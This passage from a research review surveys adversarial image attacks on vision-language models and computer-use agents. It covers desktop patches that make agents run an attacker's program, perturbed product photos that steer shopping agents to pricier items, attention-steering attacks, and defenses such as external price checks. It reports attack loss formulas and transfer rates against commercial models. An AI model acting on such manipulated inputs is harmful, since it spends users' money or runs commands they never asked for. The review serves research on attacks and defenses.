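| Requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Requests, screens and screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Request and screen, after several earlier steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |

In the last row, the agent began on an empty desktop and had to open a browser and find the social media site before it saw the patch. By then, its input also contained a record of its earlier actions, which the attacker could not have known. The attack became less reliable but still often worked.

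Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three of the four Llama 3.2 vision models, and it worked on all three in more than 90% of attempts, even with new requests and screens. It failed on the fourth, the base version of the 90-billion-parameter model, even though the first three included the instruction-tuned version of that same model.

The task is hard partly because an attempt counts only if the agent reproduces the program exactly, and even the shorter program has 33 tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.9, random sampling would produce the whole program only about 3% of the time (0.9³³ ≈ 0.03). The patch made the program slightly more likely on the fourth model, but the failure still matches what Schaeffer and colleagues found with jailbreak images.

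Aichberger and colleagues reply that an attacker could spread many patches widely. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. This estimate holds only if some of those agents run on a model the attacker optimised for.

### Shopping agents that ignore the price

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) report much better transfer to commercial models. They built 200 shopping scenes in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with one cheap and one expensive product. The user asks for the cheapest item, and the attacker alters the photo of the expensive one with ε = 8.

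The surrogates are two whole VLMs, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6. Write e for the embedding of the altered photo, o for that of the original and c for the average embedding of several hundred cheap household goods. Summed over the surrogates, the attacker minimises

− log P(click on the expensive item) + λ [ 1 − cos(e, c) + β cos(e, o) ]

where λ and β are weights. The first term is end-to-end, while the second works on the encoder and makes the expensive item resemble a basic one. On an agent built on Qwen-VL, the first term alone succeeded 45% of the time, the second alone 39%, and both together 82%. With unaltered photos, that agent chose the expensive item 4% of the time.

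| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen-VL | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% | – | – |
| Both | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Using both surrogates together raised the success rate on GPT-4o by more than the sum of their separate gains, while adding two more VLMs raised it only to 45%. The encoder term may explain why this attack transferred when other end-to-end attacks did not. Qian and Kang credit it for their attack's lead over the general-purpose attacks they ran for comparison, which reached between 18% and 36% on GPT-4o. Getting a model to click on the wrong one of two products is also much easier than getting it to reproduce a program, and it doesn't trigger a refusal.

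The similar success rates across companies are odd, though. M-Attack succeeded about three times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude 3.5, but here the two models are only six percentage points apart.

Qian and Kang call their figures descriptive and warn against reading them as rates for agents in real use. The commercial models saw a single screenshot and answered with one click position, with no further steps or chance to correct mistakes. The attacker also knew the page layout and where the product would appear, which an ordinary seller would not.

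In a check described as preliminary, the attack's success rate depended strongly on the target's encoder, falling from 82% on CLIP L/14 to 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The 82% is the rate on the agent built on a surrogate, so some of the fall may be the ordinary loss from moving to any new model. But the ranking is plausible, since EVA-CLIP is the most closely related to CLIP of the other three.

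The attack also succeeded much less often when agents had access to the page's text. Some agents read the page's code or its accessibility tree, a structured list of elements made for screen readers, where prices appear as plain text. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with screenshots alone, 52% with screenshots and page structure, and 13% with page structure alone. An agent that never sees the picture can't be fooled by it, so the 13% is better read as a measure of the test's background error.

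The wording of the user's request also mattered. In a side test, the attack succeeded 68% of the time when the user set a strict price limit, 91% when the user asked for a "budget-friendly" option and 95% when the user asked for the best deal. Looser requests leave more to the agent's impression of the product. Consistent with this, in 45% of the successful attacks Qian and Kang inspected, the agent mentioned the high price but justified it, for instance by treating the product as good value.

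### Tests on computer-use models from 2026

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, April 2026) tested four recent open models trained to operate computers, including Qwen3-VL-8B. Each agent opened a mock web shop and chose one of five similar products. The attacker could alter one photo with ε = 8 but didn't control its position or the competing products.

Their attack, PRAC, doesn't target the answer. It increases the attention the model pays to the photo as it writes its reasoning, by maximising

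log ( attention on the photo / attention on the whole screenshot )

averaged over positions and competing products. If the photo's share rises from 5% to 50%, this value rises from −3.0 to −0.7. The other products then have little influence on the choice. The table gives the average selection rate over the four models.

| Attack | Weights the attacker needs | Target product selected |
|---|---|---|
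| None | – | 21% |
| CLIP attack from the VisualWebArena study | CLIP | 20% |
| Visible text asking for the product to be chosen | None | 36% |
| Steering the model's answer | The target model | 61% |
| PRAC | The target model | 84% |

Yuan and colleagues' CLIP-made images usually fooled Qwen3-VL-8B when it saw them one at a time, so Seip and Hein go too far in concluding that CLIP embeddings do not transfer to these models. The shop test used an older attack, a smaller budget and a small photo on a larger page, and the attack had to change the model's preference. Any of these could have caused the failure.

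PRAC transfers only to further-trained versions of the models it attacks. On three of four such versions, the selection rate stayed within 3 points of the original. On the fourth, it dropped from 94% to 58% with one group of system prompts and from 81% to 35% with another. When one image was optimised on three models at once, the selection rate on GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stayed close to the rate without an attack. So PRAC threatens companies that build agents on public models, but not yet those that use closed ones.

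Adversarial images made on CLIP can still influence frontier models when the picture is prominent and the false content is well chosen. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed six current models a $50 watch next to a $440 one. All six recommended the expensive watch at first, but chose the cheap one after its photo was perturbed to match a Rolex. The perturbation came from a basic attack on a CLIP ensemble with ε = 8.

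The same study also tested a commercial browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. Zhang and colleagues gave it a screenshot of Amazon results for smartwatches, with one product photo replaced by a photo of a toy candy watch that had been altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended that listing and called the watch "more premium". Only the photo was swapped, so the text beside it presumably still described a smartwatch and helped the deception. This is a single hand-picked example, and Atlas recommended the watch but did not order it.

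Text that contradicts the altered image is a serious obstacle to these attacks, even against frontier models. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, including the words, but failed again when the question pointed the model to the article's text. Photos of medicine boxes, which carry large print, needed a budget of ε = 32. A seller who controls only a product photo can't alter the words around it.

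An image can also affect an agent long after the agent sees it. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes an attack on agents that store pictures from conversations in a long-term memory. The attack uses three CLIP surrogates because many memory systems index pictures with similarly trained encoders, which may resemble CLIP more closely than the agent's main model does.

### Visible text and icons

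With visible changes, the agent reads an instruction or notices an object that is really there, so the attacker needs no surrogate and doesn't depend on transfer between encoders. In the price test on GPT-4o, a visible "best deal" label succeeded 19% of the time and a pop-up 22%. Both did better than an invisible perturbation made on one surrogate, but worse than one made on two surrogates.

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) extends this approach by placing harmless-looking icons on screenshots to draw an agent's clicks away from the right element. The attack uses only the agent's responses to search for which icon to add and where. The paper reports near-perfect transfer across 19 models, meaning that two versions of the attack differed by about one percentage point on the same targets, not that the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

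People and other models can see the change, which is a drawback for the attacker. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of eight listings had been manipulated and asked it to find which one. It identified crude boasts in names and descriptions 97% to 98% of the time, but altered photos only 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

### Checks before the agent acts

Many agents check their own work, but this helps only if the check doesn't depend on the altered image. Wu and colleagues tested this with the captioner attack, which succeeded 31% of the time on the plain agent. In one variant, an evaluator could reject the result and trigger a second try. Another variant scored several possible actions and took the best.

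| Agent | Checker sees a clean caption | Checker sees the altered caption |
|---|---|---|
| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| With scored actions | 26% | 38% |

A checker that is fooled by the image is worse than no checker, because it approves wrong actions and makes the agent redo correct ones. A written prompt to reconsider reduced PRAC's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93% to 67%, but hardly changed it on two of the other three models. Letting an agent look things up may not help, since Zhang and colleagues found that altered photos of people also misled reverse image search.

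Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o caption each picture separately and overrule any conflicting text, which stopped nearly all captioner attacks. However, the CLIP attack had already corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so an attacker could switch to that method. The check also adds a lot of computation, because most of the pages contained more than ten pictures.

The largest reduction in attack success came from checking the price outside the model. Qian and Kang had a separate component verify the user's constraints before the agent could act, which lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 12%. Adding an encoder trained to resist adversarial images lowered it to 9%, while that encoder alone lowered it only to 58%. With both defenses, accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 96% to 87%.

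Such a check needs something definite to verify. It can confirm that a coffee machine costs less than $50, but not that a watch is the nicest of five. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, not the screen. It could block an agent that opens a terminal when the user asked for a summary of recent posts, but it would not catch the purchase of the wrong watch, because the user asked for a watch.

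## How the experiments differ and how far their numbers compare

The table sets the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues and M-Attack, from Li and colleagues, beside four other attacks.

| Attack | Goal | One image for many prompts? | Loss computed on | Surrogates | Targets | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak images, 2024 | Answer harmful requests | Yes | Text from whole VLMs | 1 to 8 open VLMs | Other open VLMs | Claude 3 Opus grades harm and usefulness |
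| M-Attack, 2025 | Describe a chosen picture | No | Embeddings | 3 CLIP encoders | Commercial assistants | Similarity above 0.3; keywords |
| PRAF-Attack, 2026 | Describe a chosen picture | No | Embeddings and inner layers | 3 CLIP encoders, DINOv2, a small VLM | Open VLMs and commercial assistants | Similarity above 0.5 |
| UltraBreak, 2026 | Answer harmful requests | Yes | Text from a whole VLM | 1 open VLM | Open VLMs and commercial assistants | A judge calls the answer harmful |
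| Desktop patches, 2025 | Write an exact program | Yes | Text from whole VLMs | 1 to 3 Llama 3.2 models | Another Llama 3.2 model | Exact match |
| Shopping photos, 2026 | Click on the expensive item | No | The click and embeddings | 2 open VLMs | Commercial assistants | Click on that item |

The first two rows differ in every column, and only M-Attack used random crops and a limit on pixel changes. M-Attack succeeded and the jailbreak images failed to transfer, but with so many differences, neither result was a reason to expect the same from the other attack. M-Attack's success does contradict the 2024 study's broader suggestion that VLMs may be more robust to gradient-based transfer attacks than image classifiers.

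Schaeffer and colleagues' overview of earlier work already showed the split. They list four studies as having shown transfer. Three of these, including AttackVLM and the Bard study, made models misdescribe pictures or give a chosen caption. The fourth is the study by Niu's group, whose result they dispute. The four studies they list as failures all tried to jailbreak models or make them produce chosen text. AttackVLM was also designed to produce a chosen caption, but it worked by matching pictures, so the goal may matter less than where the attacker computes the loss. This evidence is weak, because AttackVLM later failed on commercial assistants.

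Comparing two experiments is more informative when their rows match in more columns. UltraBreak has the same goal and number of prompts as the 2024 jailbreak images and computes the loss in the same place, but it partly transferred, so those three features together don't rule out transfer.

### Stricter thresholds

An attack usually counts as a success if its similarity score is above 0.3. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* raises this threshold to 0.5 and also gives results at higher thresholds. On the judge's scale, 0.8 means the same subject with closely related descriptions. The table covers 1,000 image pairs.

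| Target model | M-Attack, 0.5 | M-Attack, 0.8 | M-Attack, 0.9 | PRAF-Attack, 0.5 | PRAF-Attack, 0.8 | PRAF-Attack, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 22% | 6.4% | 93% | 54% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 61% | 18% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 81% | 30% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 28% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 70% | 26% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 69% | 25% | 9.0% |
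| Claude 4.7 | 53% | 13% | 2.0% | 77% | 31% | 9.5% |

M-Attack's success rate falls to between 2% and 22% at a threshold of 0.8, and to between 0.2% (on GPT-5.4) and 6% at 0.9, the strictest threshold. PRAF-Attack's success rate also falls, but less steeply. On GPT-4o, PRAF-Attack succeeds 1.4 times as often as M-Attack at 0.5 and 3.2 times as often at 0.9.

Like the strictest keyword test, a threshold of 0.9 is probably too demanding, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture might score below it. Researchers could measure how high such scores go by having an assistant describe the chosen picture twice and scoring the two answers against each other. At a threshold of 0.5, COA, an older attack that hardly transfers, scores 0% on all six commercial models, so chance matches almost never count as successes at that level.

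Li and colleagues' judge apparently gave only a few different scores. In their test on 1,000 pairs, the success rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical for both attacks and all three assistants, as are the rates at 0.6 and 0.7. In the PRAF-Attack study, a judge with nearly the same instructions used more of the scale, and M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 48% at 0.6 to 38% at 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

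### What a hundred pairs can show

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 pairs. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If two attacks are each tested on their own 100 pairs, the margin for the gap between them is about 14 points. With 1,000 pairs, the margin for a single rate shrinks to 3 points.

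Researchers usually test rival attacks on the same pairs, so they could compare two attacks more precisely by counting the pairs on which only one worked. That count can't be calculated from the totals alone.

The formula is unreliable near 100%. An attack with a true success rate of 97% would succeed on every pair in a set of 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so scores of 100% and 97% may not reflect a real difference.

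The choice of pairs also affects the success rate. When Zhao and colleagues went from 100 pairs to 1,000, M-Attack-V2's success rate dropped from 60% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. M-Attack's dropped from 40% on both models to 28% on Astra and 26% on Sol. The original 100 pairs seem to be easier than average for these two models, as they were for GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 kept its lead over M-Attack on the larger sample, which is better evidence for the improvement than either success rate.

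### One attack on one model

Within a single paper, Zhao and colleagues report several different results for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, even with the same surrogates, budget and number of steps.

| Test | Success rate | A quarter of keywords | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 76% | 78% | 57% | 18% |
| Test of step sizes | 72% | 66% | 51% | 19% |
| Tests of components and budgets | 58% | 53% | 36% | 15% |
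| 1,000 pairs | 61% | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The component and budget tests have identical scores, so they evidently share one run. The gap between 76% and 58% would be unusual even for two separate samples of 100 pairs, and the first three rows appear to use the same 100 pairs. The share of answers with half the keywords also fell, from 57% to 36%. Luna must therefore have described the pictures differently, so a change in the judge's rating of the descriptions can't explain the whole gap.

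Several things could explain why the results differ. Zhao and colleagues queried the older models at temperature 0, which makes answers much more repeatable, but they queried the newest models with default sampling, which can give a different answer to the same image each time. They also regenerated some sets of images on different hardware, and OpenAI may have changed the service between tests. Showing Luna the same images several times would measure how much its answers vary, and remaking the images with new random crops would measure how much the attack varies.

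Jailbreak studies have the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many of the differences Niu's group reported are around 5 points, half the random variation in their own scores.

### Judges and changing services

Researchers usually use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and they sometimes change the model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o judged the results on older targets and GPT-6.1 Sol judged those on newer ones. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the targets, so in that case it scores descriptions it wrote. This needn't favour the attacker, because the two texts being compared come from the same source, but a second judge from another company would be an easy check.

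AttackVLM's images fool hardly any assistant, so their scores give a rough idea of how much the scoring has shifted. The images passed the easiest keyword test in about 7% of attempts in Li and colleagues' study and about 14% in Zhao and colleagues' newer one. The newer judge may count looser synonyms as matches, or newer assistants may write longer descriptions that match more keywords by chance. Either way, a few points of any rise in keyword scores between 2025 and 2026 may not come from better attacks.

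The results also depend on who chooses the keywords. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra choose them for 900 of their 1,000 pairs. On the hundred pictures that people had also labelled, the two sets of keywords led to the same verdict in 87% to 93% of cases, but the overall rates differed by up to 9 percentage points.

Whether a jailbreak seems to transfer can depend on the definition of success. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Niu's group started from pictures of dangerous objects, such as a grenade, and counted answers that partly described the picture as successes, so a model could raise the success rate by describing the grenade. The group also counted answers that merely rephrased the harmful request.

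The target models also change, and Zhao and colleagues warn that success rates may shift as providers update them. Some studies don't identify the target precisely. The PRAF-Attack results list "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini-2.5", names that each cover more than one model. The choice of model can affect the result, since M-Attack's rate differed by 7 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Yuan and colleagues' tests. A dated version name, which Zhao and colleagues give for o3, makes it easier to repeat a test while the provider still offers that version.

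### When researchers run their rivals' attacks

M-Attack has the best record of replication. Its creators measured a success rate of 61% on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.5 with 1,000 pairs. The studies that introduced FOA-Attack, MPCAttack and PRAF-Attack, which did not involve M-Attack's creators, measured 60%, 58% and 68% for M-Attack. The gap between 58% and 68% is too large to be sampling error, but the attack succeeded on GPT-4o more than half the time in all four studies.

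The results also agree on newer models. The PRAF-Attack study and Yuan and colleagues both measured 23% on GPT-5.4. On Gemini 2.5 models, the PRAF-Attack study measured 44% and Yuan and colleagues measured 43%. On Claude 4.6 models, the PRAF-Attack study measured 44%, while Yuan and colleagues measured 42% and 49%.

These groups all ran M-Attack to show that their own attack was better, so they had little reason to get the best results from it. The groups also share members. Xiaojun Jia led the work on FOA-Attack and co-authored the PRAF-Attack study, and four of M-Attack's five creators also worked on M-Attack-V2. A replication by people with no attack of their own to promote would be stronger evidence.

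Results for other attacks vary more between studies. AdvDiffVLM, which uses a diffusion model to produce the altered image, succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test and 29% in the PRAF-Attack study, even though the second test used a stricter threshold. AnyAttack's success rate instead fell from 8% to 0.9% at the same threshold of 0.5. Neither difference can be due to chance, so the groups must have used different versions, settings or pictures.

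Missing materials and small mistakes can produce such gaps. SGHA-Attack needs a set of generated pictures that its creators haven't released, so Zhao and colleagues used a fallback from the official code, and the 1% to 4% they measured may understate the attack. SSA-CWA's code reads files in alphabetical order, which can put image 10 before image 2. Zhao and colleagues scored each image against the target it was made for, but anyone who overlooked the order would compare most images with the wrong target and find almost no transfer.

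An attack's lead can also shrink when someone else measures it. FOA-Attack beat M-Attack on GPT-4o by 15 points in its own study, by 6 in the MPCAttack study and by 3 in the PRAF-Attack study. Sometimes the order changes. Zhao and colleagues found M-Attack-V2 ahead of MPCAttack by 12 to 27 points on three GPT-6 models, while the PRAF-Attack study found MPCAttack ahead by 1 to 19 points on all six commercial models it tested. The two studies used different targets and thresholds, and one of their surrogates differed, so both results may be right, but neither settles which attack is stronger.

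Testing a rival attack with images made by its own creators avoids many of these problems. Zhao and colleagues did this in their test on 1,000 pairs, using images that FOA-Attack's creators had released. FOA-Attack led M-Attack by 8 points on GPT-6 Astra and trailed it by 8 on GPT-6 Luna.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

To find out why the jailbreak images failed and M-Attack succeeded, researchers would have to change one factor at a time. They could use a single open VLM with a CLIP encoder as the surrogate, keep the image size, perturbation budget and number of steps fixed, and vary four factors independently: the goal (a false description or a jailbreak), the number of prompts one image must serve, where the loss is computed (the encoder or the VLM's text), and whether random crops are used. Two settings for each factor would give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of image.

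Most of the combinations are straightforward to build. An attacker would cause a false description through the text by making the surrogate produce a caption of the chosen picture. An attacker could jailbreak through the encoder by matching a picture that carries the prohibited content, as in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. An encoder-only jailbreak that works for many requests is the hardest to build, because no single picture represents compliance in general.

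All 16 kinds should be tested on the same targets, starting with open models whose encoders and projectors are known. Jailbreak tests on commercial assistants would need the providers' consent. For descriptions, a judge could pick which of ten pictures an answer describes, so that guessing scores 10% and nobody has to choose a threshold. Jailbreaks would be measured by the increase in harmful and useful answers compared with an unaltered picture. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% with 80% probability takes about 390 attempts of each kind. Making every set of images several times would show how much the attack itself varies.

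If images optimised through the VLM's text failed even to cause false descriptions, while images made on an encoder succeeded on the same targets, the main cause would be where the loss is computed. If jailbreaks failed by both routes and false descriptions succeeded by both, the obstacle would more likely be the model's refusal. The factors could also interact. For example, random crops might make encoder-made images work but do little for those made through text, and a study that varied only one factor would miss this.
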